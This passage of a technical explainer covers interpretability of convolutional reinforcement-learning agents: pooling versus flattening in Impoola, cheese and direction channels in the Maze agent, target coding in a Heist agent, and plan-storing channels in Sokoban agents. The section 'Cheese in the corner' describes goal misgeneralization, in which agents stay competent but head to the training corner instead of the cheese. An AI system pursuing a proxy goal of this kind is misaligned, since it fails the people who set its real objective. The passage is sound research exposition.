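  0  4           0 -2       4 × -2 = -8       4 / 4 = 1
```

The move changes the flattened result from 4 to −8 and leaves the pooled result at 1.

Flattening also affects what the network can learn. The gradient for $W_{k,c,i,j}$ is proportional to $A_{c,i,j}$, so a training image can change that weight only if the channel is active in that cell. If a channel responds to cheese and the cheese never appears in the bottom left during training, the weights there are never adjusted in response to cheese. With average pooling, the channel has one weight per unit, so what the network learns from cheese in one place applies everywhere.

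### Impoola

Trumpp and colleagues inserted global average pooling between the last convolution and the dense layer, and called the result Impoola. They got the idea after a programming mistake in an experiment on removing weights cut only the dense layer, down to a tiny fraction of its size, and the agent still played well.

The Impoola experiments covered all 16 Procgen games, with five runs each. On the easy versions, with 200 training levels, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on unseen levels than the largest IMPALA network, with 35% fewer parameters. The two networks scored almost equally well on the training levels, so most of the difference was in generalization. On the hard versions, with 1,000 training levels, Impoola did better on both training and unseen levels. It also helped agents that used deep Q-learning (which estimates the value of each action) instead of PPO.

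These scores depend on how the agent chooses its actions. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) found from the released code that Impoola's PPO agents sample actions from their probabilities during testing. In Keshari's own experiments with other agents in the game Miner, sampling scored 5.93, always taking the most probable action scored 0.60, and random play scored 1.17. Comparisons of edits in the two networks should therefore use the same rule for choosing actions in both.

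Trumpp and colleagues measured how much position affects the agent in Bigfish, a game in which the player is a fish that eats smaller fish. They moved all the fish together by up to 8 pixels in each direction while the background stayed still. This kept the fish in the same arrangement, so the best action should rarely change. They then added up the absolute changes in the action probabilities. For example, if the probabilities of two actions went from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6, the total would be 0.6.

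The IMPALA network's probabilities varied substantially, and much more than Impoola's. Replacing each channel with its maximum reduced this sensitivity less than replacing it with its mean, even though both leave one number per channel.

The gains were largest in games where the view isn't centred on the player. In CoinRun and Ninja, the player stays in the middle of the screen, so a saw two cells right of the centre is always two cells right of the player, and a separate weight for each cell is useful. In Maze, the map stays still and the mouse moves, so the same cell can be to the left of the mouse at one step and to its right at another.

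The scores fit this explanation fairly well. On the easy versions, the original network did better only in CoinRun and Ninja, especially early in training, though it had no advantage in Caveflyer, which is also centred on the player. On the hard versions, Impoola finished with higher scores in these games too. Trumpp and colleagues suggest that position is a useful shortcut at first but makes overfitting easier later.

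Another variant averages each channel down to a 2×2 grid, which keeps rough information about position. It matched the original network in player-centred games. In the other games, it beat the original but did worse than Impoola.

Lower sensitivity to position may not explain the better scores, because pooling also cuts the input to the dense layer from 2,048 numbers to 32 in the basic network. *Mind the GAP! The Challenges of Scale in Pixel-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also reports large gains from average pooling, but attributes them to the small, well-structured input to the dense layers.

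Some information about position survives pooling. If padding makes one channel respond to cheese only near the left edge, that channel's mean still shows whether the cheese is near that edge. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) found that networks encode position this way, through which channels are active rather than which cells are.

### One feature with two meanings

Separate weights for each cell let a policy use location, but they also let one feature mean different things in different places. In the pre-Procgen version of CoinRun, for example, two small squares in the top left of the screen show the player's horizontal and vertical speed, and the horizontal one turns white when the player runs right at full speed. The layer 2b feature that detects coins also responds strongly to this white square.

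The two uses don't interfere, because coins never appear in the left half of the screen. The later layers can treat activity in the top left as speed and activity on the right as a coin. If average pooling came directly after this layer, both would add to the same mean, and the dense layer couldn't distinguish them from this feature alone.

An analyst who looks only at the patches that activate the feature most strongly could miss the second meaning. To expose it, researchers studying this network found the frame with the strongest response at each grid position and cut out the patch there, limiting how often they could reuse a frame. They arranged the patches in the shape of the screen and made weak responses transparent. The result showed coins on the right, white squares in the top left, and mostly empty space in the rest of the left half.

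The same check would be useful before editing any location feature. Writing a high value for this feature in the top left would probably make the agent act as if it were running at full speed, and wouldn't create a false coin there.

### Cheese in the corner

The training levels, not any of the architectural causes, explain why the top right is special in Maze. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the maze agents for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studies agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. They restricted the cheese to a region in the top-right corner of each maze during training, then tested the agents with cheese anywhere. An agent that had seen cheese only in the corner square ignored it elsewhere and went to the corner.

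The agent that Mini and colleagues edited, which trained with the 5×5 region, behaves less consistently. To find what decides whether it goes to the cheese or the corner, they ran it on 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose between the two and the cheese was outside the 5×5 region. Always predicting that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression, which turned a weighted sum of three distances into a probability of reaching the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time.

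| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from cheese to top-right square | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Steps from decision square to cheese | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Straight line from decision square to cheese | −0.516 | 81.7% |

All three coefficients are negative, so the agent was less likely to reach the cheese as each distance grew. The distance to the corner mattered most for prediction, which matches the pattern in the edits.

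The last row is more surprising. An ideal agent's behavior would generally depend only on the number of steps to the cheese, because later reward counts for less, so straight-line distance shouldn't matter once the regression accounts for steps. Mini and colleagues take its effect as a sign that the sight of nearby cheese triggers cheese-seeking. They are less sure of this effect than of the effect of steps, and leaving straight-line distance out lowers the regression's performance by only 0.7 percentage points.

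The architecture may explain such an effect. The layers after the edit can carry information at most 12 cells in any direction, or about 19 tiles. If the mouse is farther than that from an edited marker, the marker can't affect the activations around the mouse before the dense layer. Real cheese can affect them from farther away because the earlier layers have already spread information about it. The 12-cell limit could make distant targets harder to reach, but it would apply equally in every direction.

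Because of flattening, training with cheese only in the maze's top-right region could make the agent prefer certain parts of the screen. Smaller mazes are centered in the image, so their top-right corners are closer to the middle. On the full 25-tile grid, the cheese could appear in columns 10 to 14 for a 5×5 maze and columns 20 to 24 for a 25×25 maze. It never appeared in columns 0 to 9 or the bottom ten rows for any maze size. Training therefore never produced a cheese marker at the cheese's own position in the six leftmost columns or six bottom rows of the 16×16 grid.

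### Channels that give directions

However, the agent's preference for the corner appears before flattening. In the last convolutional layer, channel 121 seems to mean "go up". In two mazes that differed by a single wall, its activations summed to 36.7 when the path to the cheese led up and 1.9 when it led right. The high values were around the mouse, not the cheese. Channel 73 does the same for "go right".

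These channels are reliable only when the cheese is where it was during training. The table covers 25×25 mazes with the mouse at the decision square and a total above 30 in channel 73.

| Cheese location | Right leads to cheese | Right leads to corner | Mouse goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the top-right 5×5 squares | 98% | 2% | 98% |
| Outside them | 33% | 67% | 98% |

The mouse follows the channel equally often whether the cheese is inside the region or elsewhere, but when the cheese is elsewhere, the channel usually points to the corner. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because cheese inside the region also tends to be closer to the decision square.

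Channel 121 affects the agent's route. In 15×15 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where the agent rarely needs to go up, setting this channel to zero raised the share of runs in which it reached the cheese from about 40% to about 52%. But the agent doesn't depend on a few such channels alone. In one maze, it would still have gone to the cheese with 16 of the channels that looked most important set to zero.

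This suggests more specifically that edits fail away from the usual route because a marker in channel 55 has to change the direction channels near the mouse while competing with a strong signal toward the corner. The convolutions learned to produce that signal during training, so the dense layer's separate weights aren't needed to explain it, although they may strengthen it.

The direction channels also show how an agent with average pooling could solve a maze. Averaging the "go up" channel discards the mouse's position but keeps the signal to go up, because the convolutions have already compared the positions of the mouse, the walls and the cheese.

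### Separating training from architecture

The other maze agents provide a partial test, because they have the same architecture but differ in the size of the training region. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere. Since the architecture was the same, this improvement must come from the training data. But agents still used location as a substitute for the cheese until the region was quite large.

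Mini and colleagues also ran their regression on the agents trained with regions from 3×3 to 15×15, using about 550 mazes for each agent. The coefficient for the distance from the cheese to the corner was negative for all 13 agents and showed no clear trend toward zero as the region grew. It was −1.935 for the smallest region and −1.726 for the largest. The coefficient for steps was also negative for every agent. The one for straight-line distance to the decision square was negative for nine agents, zero for three and positive for one.

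If the training region alone determined how strongly the corner attracts agents, the first coefficient should probably shrink as the region grows. It persists, which could mean that the architecture contributes, but even a 15×15 region leaves out most of a 25×25 maze, so the training region could still explain this. Mini and colleagues also warn against reading much into the size of the coefficients. The regression measures how agents respond to real cheese, so it can't show whether edits become more evenly effective across the maze.

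CoinRun agents lose their preference for a location more easily. When the coin is always at the right-hand end during training, the agent learns to run right and often runs past a coin placed elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues made this much less frequent by placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere. But CoinRun keeps the player in the centre of the screen, so these results may not carry over to Maze.

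A better test would be to train four maze agents, one for each combination of flattening or average pooling and cheese placed near the corner or anywhere, and then apply the same edits to each. If only the training region matters, both agents trained with cheese anywhere should follow edits about equally well across the maze. If flattening adds to the problem, the agent with flattening and corner training should have the most uneven results.

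An easier check needs only the existing agent. The tile in column 14, row 14 is the top-right square of a 5×5 maze, where cheese appeared during training. In a 25×25 maze, the same tile is near the middle and never held cheese. An analyst could start the mouse a few steps from this tile in both mazes and write the same marker into the same cell. If the dense layer's weights for that part of the screen determine how well the edit works, it should work about equally well in both mazes. If the convolutions are steering the mouse toward the corner of the maze, the edit should work better in the small one.

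## What changes when the agent has several targets

The cheese is the only target in Maze, so a marker in channel 55 never competes with a marker for another target, though it may have to compete with a signal toward the corner. A Heist agent has up to four targets and must reach them in the right order. A master's thesis that Jonathan Shock supervised at the University of Cape Town examined how such an agent represents its current target.

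### Three keys and a gem

In a full level, the gem sits behind three layers of locks. *EnvGen* (2024) describes how the agent can only open them in sequence. The agent collects the blue key, then the green, then the red, and finally the gem. Easier levels have fewer locks, and some have none.

The Cape Town researchers trained the simplified network with PPO on unlimited levels for about 800 million steps, and it reached a steady average reward of 9.99 out of 10. They saved 60 checkpoints, but most of the results come from one of them. The general pattern also appeared at other checkpoints, but the details of individual channels changed.

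One experiment used a cross-shaped maze with no locks and a different target in each arm to test which target the agent prefers. Only the gem gives a reward, and the agent could have walked straight to it, but it went for the blue key first about 93% of the time. Heading for the blue key whenever there is one would have worked well in training, where that key opened a lock.

### The same walk with four different targets

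The main experiment varies only the target. This matters in Heist because, as *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2023) points out, the colours of the walls and background can vary between levels. So a channel's average could differ between two levels for reasons unrelated to the target.

The researchers placed the agent at the base of a T-shaped maze with a target at the end of one arm and let it walk through once. At each step they made four versions of the image, identical except that the target was the blue key, the green key, the red key or the gem. They ran the network on all four and averaged each channel over its cells. This gave four curves per channel, one for each target.

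The same channels were active in all four cases, at different strengths, and the researchers found no separate channels for separate targets. The curves rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.956 in layer 3a and 0.931 in layer 4a. The researchers concluded that these layers encode the target in how strongly shared channels respond.

The correlations are weaker evidence for this than they appear to be. A constant difference between two sequences doesn't lower their correlation, so 1, 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 5, 6 have a correlation of 1. All four images also show the same walls and the same agent position, so a channel that mostly followed the agent's movement would produce highly correlated curves even if the target had almost no effect on it.

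The heights of the curves are more informative, though a gap between two curves isn't enough to show that a channel serves more than one target. Suppose layer 4a has an 8×8 grid, and one of its channels puts a marker of 6.4 in a single cell for the blue key and nothing for the other targets. The channel's average would be 0.1 higher for blue throughout the walk, but the other three curves would coincide. Several distinct heights in one channel would therefore count against its being reserved for one target.

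Different heights could also come simply from the objects' colours. A convolution multiplies colour values by weights and adds the results, so a blue key and a red key will usually give different sums, even before training. The experiment shows that a channel's strength depends on which object is in the picture. But because the T-maze holds only one target at a time, the experiment can't show that the agent uses this strength to choose between objects.

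The first layer, 1a, has specialised channels. Five channels each detect the blue key with more than 90% accuracy, five do so for the red key, and three for the gem. The finding about shared channels applies to the later layers.

### Adding one number to a whole layer

If strength encodes the target, changing the strength should change which target the agent chooses. In the cross maze, the researchers added the same number to every cell of every channel in one layer. They tried many values and recorded which target the agent collected.

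| Layer | Number added | Target | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4a | 0 | Blue key | 93% |
| 4a | +4.8 | Green key | 94% |
| 4a | −5.8 | Red key | 52% |
| 2a | +0.30 | Red key | 75% |
| 2a | +0.40 | Gem | 12.2% |

The gem was hardest to select in layer 4a, where it peaked at 3%, and easiest in layer 1a, where it reached 50%. The agent more often collected nothing at extreme values, but it could generally still navigate.

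This edit changes every cell by the same amount, so it doesn't specify a location as the one-cell edit in Maze did, and the agent still has to get the green key's position from the image. The researchers also tried activation vectors of the kind that Mini and colleagues used to hide the cheese, and found them much less effective in Heist.

### Negative values along the route

The researchers tracked the channels through whole episodes to find out why a uniform shift would change the target. In the channels that varied most, the average jumped each time the agent collected something. Channel 18 of layer 4a, for example, rose from −12.6 at the start of an episode to −0.8 as the agent collected its targets.

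This channel had strongly negative values along the parts of the maze the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a target, the values around that target rose to nearly zero. The researchers call this spatial gating. On their account, adding a positive number makes an early stage of the game look like a later one, in which the blue key is gone and the green key comes next.

The account explains only some of the table. A larger positive shift should move the agent on to the red key and then the gem. This roughly happened in layer 2a, where the red key peaked at +0.30 and the gem became more common at +0.40. But in layer 4a the red key needed a negative shift, which should have made the game look as if it had barely started. The researchers suggest there may be some kind of wraparound effect and admit that it's hard to predict which shift will produce which target.

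In their better causal test, they set activations to zero in chosen regions. In the cross maze, they zeroed three arms and left the fourth alone. The agent went to the untouched arm every time, although the other arms were still open. When they shuffled the targets among the arms, it still avoided the zeroed ones.

They then searched for the smallest group of channels that would do this by removing channels one by one and keeping those that made a difference. Thirteen of the 32 were enough to keep the agent out of a region every time. Removing one more could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

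The researchers describe the negative values both as marking places still to visit and as suppressing later targets. The test favours the first description. If the negative values suppressed targets in a region, setting them to zero should have made the agent more likely to go there, but the agent stayed away.

But zeroing a region removes everything the edited channels encode about it, including information about its corridors. The agent may avoid the region because the later layers no longer detect a path there. Zeroing only 13 channels removes less information, but it still removes the negative values together with the rest.

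A further problem arises if the Heist network, like the CoinRun network that Hilton and colleagues designed, has a ReLU after each convolution. Negative values would then exist only before the ReLU, and the next layer would receive zeros instead. Replacing −12.6 with zero would change nothing downstream, and neither would adding 4.8 to it, because the resulting −7.8 also becomes zero. Both edits would have to act through cells that are positive or only slightly negative, and the strongly negative regions on the maps would be a by-product of the mechanism.

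An analyst could check this by setting only the negative values in a region to zero, then repeating the test with only the positive ones. If the ReLU is there, the first edit should do nothing.

### Reading the target and the direction

The researchers also trained linear probes on the layers to predict the current target and the direction to move. Layers fc1 to fc3 are the dense layers after the convolutions.

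| Layer | Accuracy for direction | Accuracy for target |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | 25.1% | 20.0% |
| 2a | 42.7% | 96.6% |
| 3a | 63.6% | 99.3% |
| 4a | 51.7% | 97.6% |
| fc1 | 62.9% | 87.5% |
| fc2 | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| fc3 | 21.1% | 20.4% |

They interpret this as two stages, in which the convolutions identify the target and the dense layers turn it into a movement. This would explain why edits to the convolutional layers can change the target without ruining navigation.

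Target accuracy clearly falls through the dense layers, but a probe reads the direction about as well in layer 3a as in fc1, and only slightly better in fc2. The maze agent also had channels for "go up" and "go right" before its dense layer, so a network can work out a direction before the convolutions are finished.

The first and last rows probably reflect the limits of the probes. Single channels in layer 1a detect blue keys with over 90% accuracy, so the layer must contain a good deal of information about the target that a probe scoring 20% failed to find. If the grid is still at full size there, the layer has 16 × 64 × 64 = 65,536 activations, which may be too many for the probe to learn from. The researchers think both kinds of information disappear in fc3 as the network compresses them into its outputs. But the agent's next move depends on those outputs, so some information about direction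 must survive, even if this probe couldn't read it.

### Looking for separate features with sparse autoencoders

A channel that responds to every target might mix several features. Suppose the blue key produces the values (2, 1) in two channels and the green key produces (1, 2). These pairs point in different directions, so there are two features, even though each channel examined alone looks like strength coding because it responds to both keys at different strengths. If the keys instead produced (1, 1) and (2, 2), the pairs would share one direction and differ only in strength.

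A sparse autoencoder can tell these cases apart, at least in principle. It rewrites the channel values $a$ at a cell as a sum of learned directions $d_k$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wa + b), \qquad \hat a = \sum_k f_k d_k + b'$$

In a common form, training reduces

$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_k f_k \|d_k\|$$

The first term measures the error in the reconstruction $\hat a$, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. In the (2, 1) and (1, 2) case, the loss is lowest when each key has its own feature. In the (1, 1) and (2, 2) case, one feature at two strengths is enough.

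The researchers trained five of these autoencoders on layer 3a and five on layer 4a. Each had 128 features, four times the layer's 32 channels, and applied the same weights at every cell. When they replaced the activations with the reconstructions, the agent reached 102% of its original performance for layer 3a and 99.6% for layer 4a.

The autoencoders had 128 features, more than enough for one per target, but they didn't learn features specific to single targets. Their features varied in strength between stages of the game, much as the original channels did. The researchers take this as evidence that the shared channels aren't just a mixture of separate target features.

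One experiment tested what the features do in a maze with each of the four targets at the end of a different arm. It set one channel, or one autoencoder feature, to a chosen value at a single location and recorded where the agent went. Setting the same channel or feature to different values could send the agent to different targets.

Most of the values that worked were well above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The researchers therefore treat these edits as a way to explore the weights, and don't claim that they reproduce what the network does in play. They put more trust in the zeroing test, since zero is within the normal range. (The edit to channel 55 in Maze has the same weakness.)

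The autoencoder could also have just copied the channels. With 128 features, it can reconstruct 32 channels perfectly by using one feature for the positive part of each channel and another for the negative part, which takes only 64. Its features would then behave like the channels because they would be copies of them. The penalty should discourage this, but only if $\lambda$ is large enough, and we'd also expect a nearly perfect reconstruction if the penalty were weak. The average number of active features per cell would help distinguish copying from a more interesting result.

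The number of features can also be misleading. *Dead Feature Counts in Sparse Autoencoders Predict Underlying Deep Q Networks' Effectiveness* (DuPlessie, 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to a deep Q-network trained on a simple task. Some features were easy to interpret, but many never activated. If the same happened in Heist, the autoencoders had less spare capacity than their 128 features suggest.

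### Can the number of targets explain the difference?

The researchers contrast their shared channels with the cheese channels in Maze and suggest that agents may represent goals differently when they have several rather than one. This is plausible, but the two agents also differ in several other ways.

| | Maze agent | Heist agent |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Cheese | Up to three keys and a gem |
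| Convolutions | 15 | 5 |
| Residual connections | Yes | No |
| Training levels | 100,000, with cheese near the top-right corner | Unlimited |
| Main layers studied | Middle of the network | Last two convolutions |

Any of these could matter, and so could the difference in methods. Mini and colleagues looked for channels whose high values followed the cheese around the maze, whereas the Heist experiment averaged each channel over the whole grid, which hides small markers.

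There may be no difference to explain. Channel 55 is called a cheese channel because it marks the cheese, but cheese is the only target in Maze. The channel might also respond to a key or a gem, perhaps at a different strength. An analyst could test this by replacing the cheese in a maze image with Heist's keys and measuring the channel's response.

CoinRun is a useful third case because Hilton and colleagues' network had the same simplified design, with few convolutions and no residual connections. Its layer 2b had separate features for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, so this design doesn't force different objects to share features. Its later features were mixtures of objects. Heist looks similar, with specialised channels in layer 1a and shared ones in 3a and 4a. Much of the contrast with Maze could therefore come from which layers the researchers examined.

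The obvious next experiment is to train the full 15-layer network on Heist with unlimited levels and compare targets at several depths. If the middle layers had a separate set of channels for each key, the number of targets couldn't be the whole explanation. Nobody seems to have done this yet, and the Cape Town researchers call replication in other games and architectures the most critical task for future work. The experiment would need an agent that plays Heist well, which PPO doesn't guarantee. In *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, PPO scored 29.6 in Heist alone and 71.0 with an added method for learning sequences of achievements.

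In both agents, positions in the activations correspond to positions on the screen. In Maze, a high value in one cell attracts the agent to the matching part of the screen, and in Heist, setting one region to zero keeps the agent out of the matching arm. The Heist result is more surprising if the edited layer was 4a, the layer shown in the maps. A cell in that layer can depend on a square of the image up to 78 pixels wide, which is wider than the screen, so the architecture alone doesn't guarantee that its value reflects what is at the matching spot in the maze.

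## Checking a finding against recurrent policies

The Maze, Heist and CoinRun agents use only the current image, while a recurrent policy also uses activations carried forward from earlier time steps. Whether an analyst can still read and edit locations in a recurrent policy depends on the layout of the policy's memory.

### Two kinds of memory

Researchers use the word "recurrent" for two quite different designs. Both build on the LSTM, which keeps a stored state $c$ and produces an output $h$. At time step $t$,

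$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot j_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The network computes $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ from the current input and the previous output. Here $f$ sets how much of the old state to keep, $i \odot j$ is the new information, and $o$ controls what the rest of the network receives.

In an ordinary LSTM, $c$ and $h$ are vectors, with a separate weight for every pair of entries. Espeholt and colleagues put an ordinary LSTM after the image network. The convolutional layers produce grids, but the network flattens them before they reach the memory, so nothing ties an entry of the memory to a place on the screen. An "IMPALA agent" doesn't always have this memory. For Atari games, the same team left the LSTM out of the deep network and gave the network the last four frames instead.

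In a convolutional LSTM (ConvLSTM), the cell state $c$ and hidden state $h$ are stacks of grids, and convolutions replace the dense weights. If every image in an episode shifts by one cell, the memory shifts by one cell too, at least away from the edges.

An agent with a vector LSTM should therefore have readable maps only in the layers before the memory, while an agent with a ConvLSTM could also have them in the memory.

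The best-studied ConvLSTM agents play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with four boxes in each level. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agents use the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. A DRC(3,3) agent has three ConvLSTM layers and makes three passes through them, called ticks, before each action.

The agent that Bush and colleagues studied has 32 channels per layer on an 8×8 grid, with one cell for each square of the board. An analyst therefore doesn't have to round tiles to cells, as they would in Maze. The network flattens its grids only after the memory.

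The memory isn't perfectly equivariant. At each tick, the network also takes the mean and maximum of every channel, transforms them, and feeds the result back to the grid. In this agent, that step has separate weights for each cell and lets information cross the whole board at once. So the architecture makes local maps likely, but researchers still have to test for them.

### Probing for future moves

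Bush and colleagues wanted to know whether the agent plans, by which they meant that it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates their consequences, and acts on the result. They guessed that a plan would consist of two facts about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

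The 1x1 probes, which read one cell at a time, did well on the agent's own movements. The table gives the average F1 score for box pushes over the four directions and "never".

| Probe | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x1 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 3x3 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

On the raw board, the 1×1 probe scored zero for up, down and left, which makes sense because the contents of one square don't reveal where a box will go next. The probe could predict this from a single cell of the agent's memory, and reading 5×5 or 7×7 cells added little.

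The agent could instead have stored its plan as a list of its next actions in order. To test this, the team trained linear probes on a layer's entire memory to predict the action 1 to 10 steps ahead. These probes had 10,240 weights, compared with 160 for a 1x1 probe, but did only slightly better than probes on the raw board. The agent seems to organise its plan by place rather than by time.

### How a plan develops

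If the agent searches for a plan, the plan should change as the agent computes. Bush and colleagues kept the agent still for the first five time steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. Over those ticks, the 1x1 probes on the last layer became better at predicting the agent's later behaviour.

The probe's score measures agreement with what the agent eventually did, so that result could just mean the agent was settling on one plan, good or bad. But the agent also solved more of the difficult levels with the extra time, so at least some of the plans must have improved.

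The team drew the decoded plans as arrows on the board. Some routes grew forward from a box and others backward from a target, often several at once. In one level, the first plan was to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target, which would have permanently blocked the corridor. A few ticks later, the arrows showed a longer route that left it open. The team designed these levels to make plans easy to see, so the examples show what the agent can do but not how often it does so.

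### Writing a plan into chosen cells

To write a label $k$ into a square, Bush and colleagues took the 1x1 probe's weights for that label, $w_k$, and added them to the memory at the matching cell:

$$g'[i,j] = g[i,j] + w_k$$

This resembles the one-cell edit in Maze, but it changes all 32 channels of a cell instead of one.

They tested the edit on levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They designed 25 levels where the agent chose its own path and 25 where it chose where to push a box, then made eight versions of each level by rotating and reflecting it. To make the edit, they wrote "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar size.

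| Route and vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, probe vectors | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path, probe vectors | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well, but their success varied a lot from one set to another, with standard deviations above 30 percentage points for the agent's path. Perhaps any large enough disturbance along the short route can send the agent the other way. When the team wrote only the direction and left the short route alone, success fell, especially for the agent's own path. Some of the 98.8% success rate therefore comes from blocking the short route rather than from writing the direction.

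A further experiment is harder to explain as a disturbance because the edit improved the agent's play, and damage to the network is unlikely to do that. In 200 other levels, a box sat next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing it straight onto the target blocked the way to another box. The agent solved none of these levels without extra thinking time. After the team wrote the right direction into one or two cells, the agent solved levels it would otherwise have failed.

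The result depended on the layer. In layer 2, writing the agent's step into the corridor worked very well, but writing the box's push worked no better than random vectors. In layer 3, writing the box's push worked much better than writing the agent's step. A cell can therefore hold a readable plan in a layer where changing the plan has little effect.

### A Sokoban agent without memory

Bush and colleagues also trained a Sokoban agent without recurrence, which is the closest of their agents to the IMPALA design. It is a residual network with 24 blocks of two convolutions each, followed by flattening, a 256-unit layer, and policy and value heads.

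The 1x1 probes worked here too. Their scores for box pushes rose until about the tenth block and then fell, while those for the agent's movements rose until about the sixteenth. This fits an agent that works out where the boxes should go and then plans its own movements. The network seems to refine its plan across blocks much as the recurrent agent does across ticks. In two of four illustrated levels, it had a complete plan for the boxes by the tenth block.

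Writing plans into cells also worked, but the team had to multiply the probe vectors by 4. A DRC agent with nine layers and one tick per time step needed the same factor even though it has memory, so the IMPALA network's lack of memory can't be the whole reason.

The scale of the activations might explain it. Suppose one network's activations are twice as large as another's. Its probe needs weights only half as large to give the same scores, but the edit has to be twice as large to have the same effect. If the edit is a multiple of the probe's weight vector, the multiplier therefore has to be four times as large. The length of that vector doesn't measure how far an activation normally moves, because the probe is trained to separate labels. An analyst could avoid the problem by measuring how much the activations differ between labels along the vector and scaling the edit accordingly.

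Edits worked very well in the first block for both types of level, even though the probes were more accurate in later blocks. Bush and colleagues suggest that the agent forms an initial plan in the first block and refines it afterwards, so an early change has more influence.

A network can clearly store future moves on a grid without memory, but the maze agent may not do so. The Sokoban network has no pooling layers, so each cell matches one square in every layer, while the IMPALA network shrinks a 25x25 maze to an 8x8 grid. An analyst could train 1x1 probes on the maze agent to predict whether the mouse will pass through each part of the maze, with the raw image as a control.

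### Path channels

Taufeeque and colleagues studied another DRC(3,3) agent and found that they could read its plans from single channels. A box-movement channel for "right", for example, has a high value at every square from which the agent will push a box to the right. They call such channels path channels. The table shows how they labelled the 96 channels in the memory.

| What the channel represents | Number of channels |
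|---|---|
| Future box movements in one direction | 20 |
| Future agent movements in one direction | 10 |
| Future movements in several directions | 29 |
| The next action, at the agent's square | 4 |
| The next action, across the whole grid | 4 |
| Positions of targets, boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

Only eight channels mainly mark where things are now, as channel 55 does in Maze, while 59 represent future movements. An analyst can test a cheese channel by moving the cheese and seeing whether the high value follows, but has to let the agent play on to see whether it makes the move a path channel predicts.

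The Sokoban agent's four channels for the next action at its square resemble the "go up" and "go right" channels in the maze agent, whose high values lie around the mouse. The Sokoban agent also has path channels for later moves, some mostly covering the next 10 steps and others roughly 10 to 50 steps. Having both kinds lets it plan two pushes in different directions from the same square. The long-term channel holds the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, and then the short-term channel for the later push becomes active.

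Many of the maps are shifted by a square or two from the board. Taufeeque and colleagues estimated each channel's offset by trying shifts of up to two squares in each direction and keeping the one that best predicted the activations. Without this correction, an analyst could write a move into the wrong square, even if the map is easy to read.

### Testing the path channels

To test whether the agent relies on its stored plan, the team erased the values that a group of channels carried over from earlier time steps, then let the network recompute those channels from the latest observation. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Because the groups differ in size, the team also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

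In a second test, they edited channels to change the agent's action at 10,000 time steps, and compared the results with those of probe-based edits.

| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next action, across the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Next action, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
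| Probe for box movements | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movements | 20.7% |

The top two rows are the least surprising, because those channels are the last step before the dense layer that picks the action. The box-movement channels are a better test of the plan. The agent-movement channels probably scored lower because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the team didn't exclude the cases where it was.

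Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes find a predictive representation rather than a causal one, because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Their results support this for the agent's movements, but for box movements the difference between 86.3% and 82.5% is within the margins of error. The test also covers only the next action, while Bush and colleagues required the agent to complete a whole route.

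### How the kernels build a plan

Because each path channel stands for a direction, the weights between channels can also be read. For example, a box pushed right from square 2 lands on square 3, where the agent can push it right again. In the channel for pushing a box right, one kernel therefore copies activity one square to the right, which extends a plan forward from a box, and another copies it one square to the left, which extends a plan backward from a target. Taufeeque and colleagues call these plan extension kernels.

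In this idealised example, the box is on square 0 and the target on square 6. The numbers are the activity in the "right" channel.

```
square                  0   1   2   3   4   5   6

start                   1   0   0   0   0   1   0
after 1 convolution     1   1   0   0   1   1   0
after 2 convolutions    1   1   1   1   1   1   0
```

The two halves meet in the middle to form a complete route. The kernels alone would also spread activity onto square 6 and beyond, but in the real network, negative contributions from the observation and the channels that mark targets prevent this.

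Other kernels pass activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. These kernels have smaller weights, so a plan usually continues straight while it can. If two directions compete at the same square, the short-term channels suppress each other until the stronger one dominates. In a level with two equally good routes, both stayed active when the team set the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels to zero.

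The location feature in Maze represents where something is, and later layers compute how to act on it. In Sokoban, the kernels between the maps do part of that computation, because they encode how each push changes a box's position. These kernels form part of a model of the game that nobody built into the agent.

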